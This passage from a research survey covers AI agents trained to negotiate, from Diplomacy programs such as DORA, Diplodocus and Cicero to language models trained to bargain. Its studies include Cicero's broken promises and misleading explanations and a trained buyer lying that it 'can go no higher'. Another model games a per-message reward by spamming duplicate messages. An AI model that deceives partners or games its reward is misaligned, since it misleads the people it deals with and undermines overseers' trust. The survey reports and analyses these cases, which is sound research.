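Bargaining in Diplomacy differs from dividing a surplus because the scores always add up to 100%. The seven players have no joint gain to share, and two allies can profit only at the expense of the others. There is also no fixed disagreement point, because how well a player does without allies depends on which other players have joined forces. But two neighbours who would both gain from an alliance still have to settle whose unit will take a province and whose will support it, and the one who takes it usually gains more. If both units move in, they block each other, and if both offer support, neither moves. In no-press games, the players have to solve this problem without exchanging messages.

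### DORA, trained from scratch

Gray and colleagues trained SearchBot's network to imitate above-average human players in 46,148 online games. On each turn, the agent considers a few likely sets of orders for every player and searches for an equilibrium of that turn, assuming that everyone will follow the network's imitation of human play afterwards. It did not train by playing against people or copies of itself. In 116 anonymous games with people on a Diplomacy website, its average score was 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points.

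Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play without any human games. It has one network that proposes orders and another that estimates how well each player will score from a given position. A practice turn works like this:

1. The first network proposes up to 50 sets of orders for each of the seven players.
2. The program approximates an equilibrium among these proposals, using the second network to judge the positions they lead to.
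3. It makes small changes to some of the proposals and adds any that would earn clearly more against that equilibrium.
4. The seven copies play the equilibrium, with some random moves for exploration.
5. Training shifts both networks towards the result, so that the first proposes the equilibrium orders more often and the second predicts the equilibrium scores better.

The third step is there because a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders on a turn, and an untrained network might never propose the good ones.

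This worked very well in a two-player version of the game, which is zero-sum. DORA averaged 78% against leading human players after a correction for luck, although agents trained specifically to beat it usually could. In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues tested it by placing one copy of an agent among six copies of another. The table shows the single agent's average score.

| Single agent | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-started agents |
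|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-started agent | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

One DORA scored below 14.3% against six SearchBots, and one SearchBot scored far lower still against six DORAs. If either agent were simply the stronger player, it should have scored above 14.3% when playing alone against six copies of the other.

Agents from two DORA runs that differed only in their random seeds also did poorly when placed in each other's games. A single agent from one run scored 3.2% among six from the other, and the reverse pairing gave 7.5%. The most likely explanation is that each run had settled on its own conventions. A support order works only if it matches the other player's move exactly, and an agent will get no help from neighbours that expect to attack the same place it does. Bakhtin and colleagues present this result as strong evidence that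 Diplomacy has several incompatible equilibria. However, it comes from only one pair of runs, and the low scores may partly reflect that each network evaluates positions poorly when its own copies would never have reached them.

The outsider bears almost all the harm from the mismatch. Six DORAs playing with one SearchBot have an average score of 16.5% each, slightly more than they would with a seventh copy. In Diplomacy the majority can cooperate with one another, whereas two bargainers with incompatible demands both lose the deal.

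### Self-play that starts from human games

The human-started agent in the table began with networks trained on human games and then practised with copies of itself. It did extremely well among SearchBots and extremely badly among DORAs. Where training started largely determined which players the agent could do well among, much as it determined the splits that Roth and Erev's simple learners reached.

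To get this result, Bakhtin and colleagues had to limit how far practice could change the agent. They kept the original human imitator as the source of proposed orders throughout the practice games, so the copies could choose only among moves that people might plausibly make. They also stopped training early. The agent scored 36.3% among SearchBots after 50,000 updates but 28.4% after 300,000. When the network that proposed orders could change during practice, the agent scored only 20.5% after 100,000 updates and 18.6% after 300,000.

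This resembles the language drift in the previous section, except that the agents' moves, rather than their words, drifted away from human conventions. SearchBot is only a stand-in for people, but a reasonable one, since it had done well with them. Stopping training early is a crude remedy because it also ends any useful learning still under way.

### The anchored objective

Anchored self-play lets practice continue but charges the agent for departing from a human model. In the version that Diplomacy researchers use, called piKL, each player i maximises

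uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ × KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ).

Here πᵢ is the player's policy, π₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's policies, and uᵢ is the player's expected score. The anchor τᵢ is a fixed imitation of human play. The KL divergence measures how far the policy is from the anchor:

KL(π ‖ τ) = sum over actions a of π(a) × log(π(a)/τ(a)).

The divergence between the agent's policy and the human policy is zero if the two are identical and large if the agent often does things that people almost never do. The number λ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. With a very large λ the agent imitates people, and with λ at zero it tries only to maximize its score.

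If Q(a) is the average score that action a earns against the other players, the best policy under this objective is

π(a) proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

The player starts from the human probabilities and raises those of the actions that score well. Suppose it can either support or attack an ally. People in this position support the ally 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time. The expected score is 0.20 for supporting and 0.25 for attacking.

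| λ | Factor in favour of attacking | Odds of attacking | Probability of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | exp(0.05/0.1) ≈ 1.65 | 1.65 to 9 | 15% |
| 0.01 | exp(0.05/0.01) ≈ 148 | 148 to 9 | 94% |

At the higher λ, the player attacks only a little more often than people do. Attacking every time would incur a penalty of 0.1 × log(10), or about 0.23, but raise the score by at most 0.05. At the lower λ, the penalty is only about 0.023, so attacking every time is worthwhile.

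If the two actions had equal value, the player would attack exactly 10% of the time, whatever λ was. The anchor therefore has the most influence where the score gives no reason to prefer one action, as when a player chooses between two equally good conventions. The other players also have the same penalty during practice, so a player who follows the human convention is likely to find partners who follow it too, which increases the value of following it. An agent can then improve its tactics while still cooperating the way people do.

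That is the hope, but no theorem guarantees it for seven players. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) proves that its version of the method converges, but only for two-player zero-sum games. The method is also related to Follow the Regularized Leader, and Kamp and Fish showed that the reference strategy in that algorithm can affect how a surplus is split. An anchor may therefore preserve human habits about who gets what as well as how to coordinate.

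### Why Diplodocus assumes that others are more human than itself

Bakhtin and colleagues used this objective to train two agents, both called Diplodocus. The training procedure closely follows DORA's. The main change is that the equilibrium search on each turn includes the penalty, with a human anchor that stays fixed throughout.

Diplodocus also uses several values of λ instead of one, because some people play mostly by habit and others calculate carefully. When it plans a move, it assumes that each player's λ is equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. But it then chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001, so in the example above it would attack the ally practically every time.

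The different values serve different purposes. High values help to predict other people, who do have habits. An agent that applied a high value to itself would copy human mistakes along with human conventions. The other players don't know that they are facing an unusually calculating opponent, so it makes sense to predict that they will treat it like an ordinary one. (On the first turn Diplodocus uses larger values, including for itself, so that its openings are varied and look more like human ones.)

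During play, Diplodocus therefore comes close to a best response to a model of human players. This model has fewer quirks to exploit than a plain imitator because it assumes that players also try to score well, which makes its simulated players less likely to throw a position away.

### The tournament

Sixty-two people, ranging from beginners to experts, then played 200 no-press games. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that one player was a program but not which one. The participants were paid by the hour to remove a motive for collusion. Four agents played 50 games each. The "High" version of Diplodocus was trained with λ values of 0.01 and 0.1, and the "Low" version with 0.0001 and 0.1.

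| Agent | Partners in training | Average score | Standard error | Rank among 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Anchored copies | 27% | 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Anchored copies | 26% | 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | Human model | 23% | 4 | 6 |
| DORA | Copies, no human data | 13% | 3 | 32 |

The rankings include everyone who played at least five games and adjust for opponents' strength and each player's assigned country. The second-ranked player, a human, averaged 25% over 13 games, with a standard error of 6 points.

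In the tournament, the Diplodocus agents did clearly better than DORA but not clearly better than BRBot, which had trained as a best response to a human model. The difference of 4 points between Diplodocus-High and BRBot has a standard error of nearly 6. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that the tournament also doesn't show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. DORA scored poorly for an agent with superhuman tactics in the two-player game, but its score was close to the 14.3% of an average player, so training from scratch had not made it helpless in games with people.

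Games between programs showed clearer differences. Against a mixed population of agents, the Diplodocus versions scored 28% and 29%, BRBot 18% and DORA 13%, with standard errors of about 1 point. But five of the eight agents in that population used the same planning method as Diplodocus, with the same kind of human anchor. An agent that models its opponents as planning this way has an advantage in that population that it may not have among people.

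Bakhtin and colleagues also gave three expert players seven games by each agent to review, without identifying the agents. All three named a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, though not always the same one. One called Diplodocus-Low "very weak", while another called it exceptional. Their comments on the other two agents fit how those agents had trained. BRBot offered support to nearly everyone, sometimes to its own detriment, and then attacked when it saw an opening. DORA fought too many neighbours at once. One expert said it didn't seem to account for vindictiveness, citing a game in which it repeatedly appeared to expect that Russia would not attack. DORA had trained against copies of itself, which don't hold grudges, so it had no experience of vindictive opponents.

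Even with anchoring, Diplodocus played differently from an ordinary person. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), expert players look back on its unusual strategies, such as moving into one of Austria's home centres early in one game. Players of no-press Diplomacy often treat that as an act of war, but Diplodocus finished in an extremely strong position.

### Cicero

Cicero plays the full game, in which players negotiate in writing. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cicero combines an anchored planner with a language model. This design resembles the haggling agent built by He and colleagues, in which one part chose what to do and another put it into words.

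The language model has 2.7 billion parameters. It learned by imitation from 40,408 online games in which people had exchanged about 12.9 million messages. The researchers labelled each message with an "intent", meaning the moves that the sender and the recipient would most likely make if the conversation ended there. The model learned to write messages that fit a given intent. During a game, Cicero repeats the following steps whenever it sends or receives a message:

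1. An imitation model predicts each player's moves from the board and from that player's conversation with Cicero.
2. The planner corrects these predictions for what would be in each player's interest, using the anchored objective.
3. Cicero chooses the moves that do best against the corrected predictions, with a slight preference for moves that people would make after such a conversation.
4. For the player it is writing to, it picks the moves that would help Cicero most among those the player might realistically make.
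5. The language model turns the two sets of moves into a message.
6. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would give away too much.

Bakhtin and colleagues show how this works in a position where Cicero, playing France, has offered England a truce. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will withdraw, and withdraws its own as promised. If England answers that France can't be trusted, Cicero expects an attack and strikes first. If England agrees but also asks Cicero to move two armies away, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps the armies where they are, because moving them would leave France too exposed.

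Cicero learned to judge positions through self-play, while its human anchor stayed fixed. The anchor came from games in which people had talked, so it already contained some of the coordination that talking produces. The copies of Cicero didn't talk to each other during self-play, because simulating the conversations would have taken too much computation. Cicero's messages therefore come from imitating people, with a planner steering what it says. Training never rewarded it for persuading anyone, and its language had no chance to drift as the language of some earlier dialogue agents did.

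Cicero entered 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. The players had not been told that a program was in these particular games, and only one said afterwards that they had suspected it. The result shows that the whole system can compete with people, but not how much the conversation contributed, because a no-press agent like SearchBot had already reached a similar score without any.

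### Did Cicero deceive people?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that their planner had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". The survey *AI Deception* (2023) disputes this, stating that Cicero "engages in premeditated deception", breaks agreements and tells outright lies. In one example, Cicero made a commitment that, according to the survey, it never intended to keep. In another, it played Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement and then gave the Russian player a misleading explanation. Cicero also led a player to think it had a girlfriend.

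Both descriptions can be partly right, because the design makes only one kind of lie unlikely. Cicero writes each message to fit the moves it plans at that moment. Several other routes to a false or misleading message remain:

- Cicero can promise something, recalculate after the next message and change its plan. It has no reason to keep its word except the slight preference in step 3.
- Its intents for later turns come from a model that imitates people and not from the planner, so a promise about next year may not correspond to any plan.
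- The filter for contradictions is imperfect. In a test it caught 65% of the messages it should have removed.
- Another filter holds back messages that would reveal a harmful truth, so a victim may hear friendly remarks and nothing about the coming attack.
- Intents cover only moves on the board, so nothing in them ties a remark about a girlfriend to the facts. Such a remark probably came from imitating how people chat.

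It is often impossible to tell from a transcript alone whether Cicero was already planning to break a promise when it made it, but broken promises are easier to count. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games in which people filled 69 seats and copies of Cicero the other 99. The people knew they were playing with a program. The researchers used a parser to extract promised moves from the messages, then compared them with the orders that followed. They found a broken commitment in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5% of people's messages to each other.

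This weakly supports the view that Cicero breaks its word less often than people do. Cicero sent nearly twice as many messages per seat as people did, and per player per game, the same figures come to about 1.3 broken commitments for Cicero and 1.4 for people. The detector was also inaccurate. Only about half of the cases it flagged were real, it missed almost three in ten real cases, and it could detect a broken alliance only if somebody had named a specific move.

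People marked 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. But they were poor at detecting lies, catching only 5 of the 45 that other people admitted to telling them. They lied in about 5% of their own messages to Cicero and 2% of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied more to Cicero because they thought it wouldn't hold a grudge.

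### Did Cicero persuade them?

To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned moves before each round of talks. A suggestion counted as successful if the recipient hadn't planned the move but ordered it after the talks. People adopted 21.1% of the new moves that other people suggested and 10.9% of those that Cicero suggested. The persuasion detector was correct in about four in five of its cases, which made it more reliable than the detector for broken commitments.

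The gap may have causes besides Cicero's wording. By the end of a game, people could identify the program fairly reliably and may have discounted its advice for that reason. Cicero also considers only the current turn when it plans a conversation. It doesn't model how a favour or a kind word now could build a relationship that helps it later, which Bakhtin and colleagues list among its limitations. Strong human players spend much of their time building such relationships.

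Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It had 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally strong. It ended with more supply centres than people did with each of the seven countries, though only barely with Italy.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero in which three copies could send messages and four could not. The most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres compared with sending random messages from old games, with an uncertainty range of −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. They conclude that Cicero wins mainly through strategy. This conclusion is convincing for games among copies, but the copies share a planner and a human anchor and can often guess each other's moves without talking. Messages may matter more in games with people, who would probably find a silent player in the full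 game suspicious.

*Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses estimates of each position's value from Cicero's planner to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive, so that a player can be warned before accepting them.

### Newer agents built on language models

*DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) uses a general-purpose language model to play no-press Diplomacy. The agent reads a description of the board and chooses orders for one unit at a time, taking its earlier orders into account. It therefore chooses among about 26 orders for each unit, rather than among an enormous number of combinations for all units at once.

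DipLLM learned from games played by DipNet, an older agent that imitates people, rather than by self-play. A piKL search anchored to DipNet estimated how good the orders in those games were, and the language model learned to prefer the better ones. DipLLM therefore picked up some of DipNet's human habits through the anchor. In games against a mixed population of agents, DipLLM scored 23.0%, Cicero's no-press policy 20.8% and DORA 5.7%. None of the agents searched ahead during these games, which removed one of Cicero's strengths, but DipLLM also won more than an average share of games against six copies of Cicero that did search. Xu and colleagues estimate that DipLLM needed only 1.5% as much training data as Cicero. They tested it only against other programs, so it is unknown whether DipLLM cooperates as well with people as Diplodocus did.

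For the full game, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) introduced software that lets any language model play without special training. After each round of talks, the software prompts the model to record its agreements and whether it plans to keep them. A researcher can compare these notes with the messages and orders. If the notes are accurate, this comparison gives more direct evidence of a planned betrayal than a transcript does. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses a language model to label tactics such as reassurance in the messages of people and programs, and relates these tactics to success in the game.

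In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a large model, Qwen3-235B, by reinforcement learning in the full game. They ran games in groups of 16 from the same conditions and reinforced what the model did in those that went better than average. The model earned 1 point for each supply centre it gained, a smaller bonus for being ahead of its starting position, and 0.02 points for each message it sent while negotiating moves. They did not penalise it for departing from the original model.

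One of the two training runs improved. The other levelled off, apparently because the model in that run never learned to use the command that ends a phase of the game. In the successful run, the model increasingly wrote as Napoleon, with imperial titles. It also sent more and more duplicate messages, an easy way to collect 0.02 points at a time. More surprisingly, it began to write duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned no points.

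Some of the new habits may have been useful. When Yan and colleagues described ten of them, such as building coalitions and returning favours, to an untrained model, its average game score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. Because the test used ten games in each condition and put all ten behaviours in one prompt, it can't show which of them helped. The researchers also didn't train an anchored version, so it is unclear whether a penalty like the one in Diplodocus would have kept the useful habits and prevented the duplicate messages.

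## Language models trained to bargain

The dialogue agents of 2017 and 2018 learned both English and bargaining from the same few thousand conversations. A large language model learns from an enormous amount of human text before anyone trains it to bargain, so it can often write a sensible offer after reading the rules. It also picks up some human habits of haggling, and two copies that practise together start from those habits even if nobody shows them a recorded negotiation. DORA, by contrast, learned Diplomacy starting from random play.

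The main thing to check is still who the model practiced against, which is nearly always another language model. None of the studies below trained a model by having it bargain with live people, and only one first trained some of its agents on recorded human negotiations.

### Self-play without example negotiations

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on the free-text version of Deal or No Deal. The model received the rules but no example dialogues. Each round of training had four steps:

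1. Two copies of the model play 500 games.
2. The program computes the average score.
3. It keeps each player's side of a dialogue if that player scored above the average.
4. The model trains to imitate the dialogues that were kept, and the next round begins.

After up to ten rounds, the average score in self-play had risen from 0.4 to 5.8. Liao and colleagues also had online workers play 1,175 games with models from different stages of training. In the original game, the model's score with people rose from 0.8 to 4.9. By contrast, the agents that Lewis and colleagues trained for reward in 2017 did worse with people than the imitator they started from.

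Most of this improvement came from following the rules. The untrained model invented items, forgot its own values and submitted divisions that contradicted what it had just agreed. It reached a valid deal in 6.8% of games with a copy of itself and 13.3% of games with people. After ten rounds of training, it did so in 96.4% and 76.5%. Dividing the scores by the agreement rates gives roughly 6 points per completed deal with people, both before and after training. Liao and colleagues did a more careful analysis and found the same thing. Among games with people that ended in a deal, the correlation between the number of training rounds and the model's score was −0.04. Only 49% of the trained model's games with people ended in a Pareto-optimal deal.

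The filter in step 3 helps explain this. When the average score is 0.4, almost any completed deal is above average, so the first round mainly teaches the model to finish a game. A dialogue needs a good deal to pass the filter only later, when the average is close to 6. By then the filter is selecting from the model's own dialogues, which have become shorter and less varied.

GPT-4 also checked the self-play messages for impossible offers, broken agreements and lies about values. The share of messages with such a fault fell from 27% to 6%. Liao and colleagues take this as a sign that sending mostly honest messages is a reasonable strategy, but the measure counts mistakes as well as lies, and a model that stopped making mistakes would produce the same fall.

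### Cooperative and competitive rewards

The same game can be made friendlier or more hostile by changing the reward to

own points + λ × partner's points.

The original game has λ = 0. With λ = 1 the two players share one score, and with λ = −1 one player's gain is the other's loss. In the cooperative version, the score rose from 0.7 to 12.1 in self-play. With people, it rose from 4.6 to a peak of 11.6, then declined in later rounds.

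Training failed only in the strictly competitive version, even though this is a two-player zero-sum game, where theory gives self-play its strongest guarantees. Copies of the model learned to reach valid agreements with each other, but the model got no better against GPT-4, and in preliminary games with people it failed to reach an agreement about 95% of the time.

Each player is supposed to end a game by submitting the items it will take, but the copies had settled on submitting the items their *partner* should take. Suppose two copies agree that A gets the book and the hat and B gets three balls. A then submits the balls, B submits the book and the hat, and the two entries still add up to the whole pool. A person playing as B would also submit the balls, and the deal would fail. Liao and colleagues attribute this convention to the shortage of successful games in the early rounds, since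 a strange habit that occurs in a few of them can spread quickly. The training never came near the equilibrium that the minimax theorem describes.

So a human starting point doesn't rule out private conventions. Liao and colleagues suggest several reasons why the other two versions didn't develop them. Ten rounds may have been too few for the copies to overfit to each other, or better language models may be more robust. A model trained on text by many writers may also act a little like a population of partners.

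A model needs to be good enough at the start to improve through self-play. Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA-2-70B, two open models that Liao and colleagues tried, completed too few games to improve. Kolluri and Zhu (2025) had a similar problem in *Training an Expert Negotiator* with a much smaller model of 1.5 billion parameters. After self-play alone, only 25% of its games followed the required format. In one run, the model first imitated GPT-4o-mini and then alternated imitation with reinforcement learning. It outscored GPT-4o-mini in 65% of the last 20 games, but other runs did much worse.

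### Starting from human negotiations

Liao and colleagues also tested what recorded negotiations add. They first trained GPT-3.5 to imitate 300 successful human games from the 2017 data and then applied self-play. For comparison, they repeated this with a similar number of games that GPT-4 had played against itself. These are the scores in the original game:

| Stage | Human games: self-play | Human games: with people | GPT-4 games: self-play | GPT-4 games: with people |
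|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 5.3 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| One round of self-play | 6.0 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Two rounds | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Three rounds | 6.1 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 3.6 |

After imitating 300 human games, the model scored 4.8 points with people, about the same as it did with self-play alone. Two rounds of self-play after the imitation then added nearly a point. The drop from 5.8 to 3.6 in the last column is a reason for caution, though it could partly be noise, because the games with people were spread over many models.

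The best scores are close to the 6.0 that pairs of people averaged in 2017, but Liao and colleagues paid workers 20 cents per point, whereas the 2017 workers received a mostly flat fee. A worker paid by the point loses money by walking away from a poor deal, so the newer agents probably faced less resistance.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

Most of the 2026 studies replaced filtering with a method called group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. Filtering treats a deal just above the average exactly like an excellent one and learns nothing from failures. GRPO uses every outcome. It runs several negotiations from the same starting conditions and gives each one an advantage:

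advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, use groups of eight. Take the lamp from the first section, which the seller values at 60 and the buyer at 100. A model plays the buyer eight times, and its reward is its share of the surplus of 40, or zero if there is no deal. The outcomes here are invented:

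| Outcome | Negotiations | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at 70 | 1 | 0.75 | +1.47 |
| Deal at 76 | 1 | 0.60 | +0.88 |
| Deal at 80 | 2 | 0.50 | +0.49 |
| Deal at 84 | 1 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| Deal at 90 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.49 |
| No deal | 2 | 0 | −1.47 |

The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.255. Training makes the model more likely to write the words in the first four rows and less likely to write those in the last two. The deal at 90 left the buyer better off than no deal, but training still discourages it because its reward is below average.

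Suppose the model opened with a very low offer in three of these negotiations, the one that ended at 70 and the two that failed. Their average advantage is −0.49, so training makes very low openings rarer. If the seller, the model's practice partner, had made one more concession and one of the failures had also ended at 70, the average reward would rise to about 0.47. The three advantages would then be +1.19, +1.19 and −1.98, with an average of +0.13, so that one concession would lead training to make very low openings more common instead.

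GRPO computes its baseline from the group, so it doesn't need a second network to predict rewards. If all eight negotiations earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the outcomes. Every word in a negotiation receives the same advantage, so a greeting gets as much credit as a clever counter-offer. Most versions also limit how much one batch can change the model and penalise it for moving away from the starting model. The penalty has the same form as the one in anchored self-play, but the anchor is usually a general-purpose language model rather than one fitted to people's bargaining.

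### A buyer that practised with a fixed seller

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train a buyer with 30 billion parameters. The reward is "verifiable" because a program can calculate it from the price, without a person or another model judging the conversation. The seller was Qwen3-30B, the same model the buyer started from, and it stayed fixed during training. The program blocked any attempt by the seller to sell below cost, so the buyer couldn't profit from that mistake.

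The products came from a set of Amazon price histories, with 802 for training and 128 for testing. Each side had a private limit. The buyer's reward for a deal was

(budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|,

kept between −1 and 1. No deal was worth zero, and an offer above the budget or in the wrong format ended the negotiation with a reward of −1. In some cases the seller's cost was above the buyer's budget, so the buyer did best by leaving.

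Liu and colleagues divide the training run into four phases:

- **Updates 0 to 12.** The untrained buyer opened close to its budget. It quickly learned to open much lower, and its share of the surplus rose.
- **Updates 12 to 20.** Its openings became so low that the seller often walked away. Conversations dragged on, and the agreement rate fell to its lowest point.
- **Updates 20 to 30.** The buyer raised its opening offers a little and closed more deals.
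- **Updates 30 to 60.** Its openings fell again, but this time the agreement rate stayed near 90% and the conversations grew longer.

They attribute the last phase to better persuasion. That is plausible, but the curves would look the same if the buyer had only learned how long this particular seller holds out. They didn't test the buyer without its messages. In one published example, a buyer with a $56 budget bargains for a beauty product listed at $70. It offers $10, then $25, then $30, and says "I can go no higher." The seller accepts. The buyer could have paid $26 more, and nothing in the reward discouraged the false statement.

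The tests compared the trained buyer with its untrained version and with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 set to reason at length. The table gives average rewards, with failures counted as zero.

| Seller | Untrained buyer | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.27 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Told to beg for a higher price | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
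| Told to insult and threaten | −0.16 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Told to refuse nearly everything | −0.37 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The trained buyer kept its lead with every seller, so it had learned more than the quirks of one partner. But against the GPT-5.4 seller, its reward was about half what it earned against the familiar seller, and its agreement rate fell from 92% to 75%. The GPT-5.4 buyer closed 91% of its negotiations with the same seller. The hostile sellers are a milder test than they sound, because Liu and colleagues created them by changing the seller's instructions, apparently without changing the underlying model. A change of tone may leave much of how that model concedes intact.

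### Imitation and reward training that pull apart

Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in two stages. The models first imitated negotiations that DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, had conducted with itself. They then trained with GRPO by bargaining against a fixed GPT-4.1, with the buyer and seller roles assigned at random. Neither stage used human bargaining data.

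The two stages had nearly opposite effects. These are some of the results against GPT-4.1:

| Stage | 8B buyer's share of the surplus, per deal | 14B seller's agreement rate | 8B seller's rate of bad deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.4% | 97.3% | 4.0% |
| After imitation | 40.8% | 49.3% | 0.5% |
| After reward training | 20.4% | 99.0% | 4.0% |

The last column covers cases in which the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so any deal would leave at least one side worse off. The column shows how often the seller agreed to a price below its own limit in these cases. Against o3-mini, which it hadn't trained against, the reward-trained 8B seller did this 6.5% of the time, more often than before any training.

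Imitation taught the models to hold out. This helped especially with cheap items, where the two limits are close together. For the cheapest fifth of items, the 8B buyer's share against o3-mini rose from 1.8% to 31.5%. Reward training then removed this advantage, and most results ended within two percentage points of where they began.

Bergemann and colleagues trace the conflict to the reward. The surplus part of the reward is zero whether the model sensibly walks away or accepts a loss, while a profitable deal always earns something. They argue that this pushes the model towards closing deals.

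This explains the 14B seller's results fairly well. After imitation, the seller averaged at most about 68% of the surplus per deal but closed only half of its negotiations, so it earned no more than about 34% across all of them. After reward training, it averaged 40.2% per deal and closed nearly all of its negotiations, so its share across all of them rose to about 40%.

Trading price for more deals can't explain why the 8B buyer did worse overall after reward training. After imitation, it closed 69.8% of its negotiations and earned about 28% of the surplus across all negotiations. After reward training, its share per deal was 20.4%, so it would have earned less overall even if it had closed every negotiation. The reward also included up to 1.5 points for well-formed and consistent actions, compared with at most 1 for surplus, which may have shifted training away from improving surplus.

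Liu and colleagues also gave zero reward for a failed negotiation, yet their buyer learned to bargain much harder. The zero reward therefore can't be the whole cause. The studies differ in many other ways, including model size, negotiating partner and the penalty for bad offers, so it's unclear which difference mattered.

### Small sellers and the training settings

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) used GRPO to train four sellers of different sizes from Google's Gemma 4 family. All four practiced against the same two fixed OpenAI models as buyers, GPT-5.4-mini in 80% of negotiations and GPT-5.5 in the rest. Tabacof and Joglekar then tested the sellers against two other buyers, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, a later OpenAI model.

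The two sides bargained over contracts with seven to ten terms, some of which they valued differently. In one negotiation over a car, the trained 12-billion-parameter seller would accept $40,000, below its target of $42,500, if the deal included a service plan and accessories. The seller's score for a contract runs from 0 for its worst contract to 1 for its best. Failing to reach a deal carries a penalty of 0.3, so even the worst contract is better than none and the seller never has a good reason to leave.

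They also varied the learning rate, which sets how much each batch changes the model. The table shows the gain over the untrained seller against the two test buyers:

| Parameters | Gain, lower rate | Gain, tripled rate | Score, tripled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| 12 billion | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| 31 billion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.62 |

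At the lower rate, small models seem barely able to learn. Tripling the rate removes most of that pattern, even though those models trained for about half as many steps. A small model's disappointing result may therefore be due to the settings. This is also a reason for caution about Bergemann and colleagues' pilot. Each seller trained only once, and the two smallest have a different architecture from the others, so the study can't isolate the effect of size.

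*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model and concluded that this kind of training raises a bargainer's earnings more effectively than adding parameters. Tabacof and Joglekar point out that it compared one trained model with larger untrained ones. In their data, the smallest seller scored 0.46 after training at the tripled rate, while the untrained 12-billion-parameter seller scored 0.53. That untrained seller also did about as well as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra in the seller's role.

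After training, the larger sellers named specific terms in their first message far more often. The 12-billion-parameter model did so in 2.4% of negotiations before training and 76.6% after training at the tripled rate, while the largest model went from 26% to 99.7%. These openings asked for contracts worth about 0.75 to the seller, and the final deals were worth about 0.13 less. The openings may not explain the gains, because the 4.5-billion-parameter seller gained the most and opened this way in only about a fifth of its negotiations.

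A seller can learn to raise its score by taking more from the buyer or by finding contracts that suit both sides better. At the lower learning rate, the two larger sellers gained mostly by taking more from the buyer, whose losses equalled about nine tenths of the seller's gain. At the tripled rate, the buyer's losses were only about half of the seller's gain, and the two sides' combined score rose. The reward counted only the seller's side in both cases.

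One further run used the smallest model and ten times the lower rate. Its average score across the two test buyers rose by 0.05, but the seller did far better against GPT-5.6-Terra, which comes from the same family as the practice buyers, than against Claude Sonnet 5. The gap was 0.175 points, compared with at most 0.079 for the other versions of this seller. Its messages also degenerated, with 92% containing stray fragments of the code it used to submit offers. The study had only one test buyer from each family, so it can't show whether the family caused the gap, but a test with only OpenAI buyers would have missed it.

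### Several models learning at once

A fixed partner can't adapt as the learner changes. Fewer studies let both sides learn, and Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) offer the most direct comparison of the two approaches in *Used Car Salesbots?*. They trained Qwen3-8B as a buyer against a fixed seller, as a seller against a fixed buyer, and in both roles at once. In the last case, both roles used the same trained weights, and the instructions specified which role to play.

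In each round, both sides send a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. The researchers varied who knew the other side's limit. They trained the models with GRPO and the related method CISPO.

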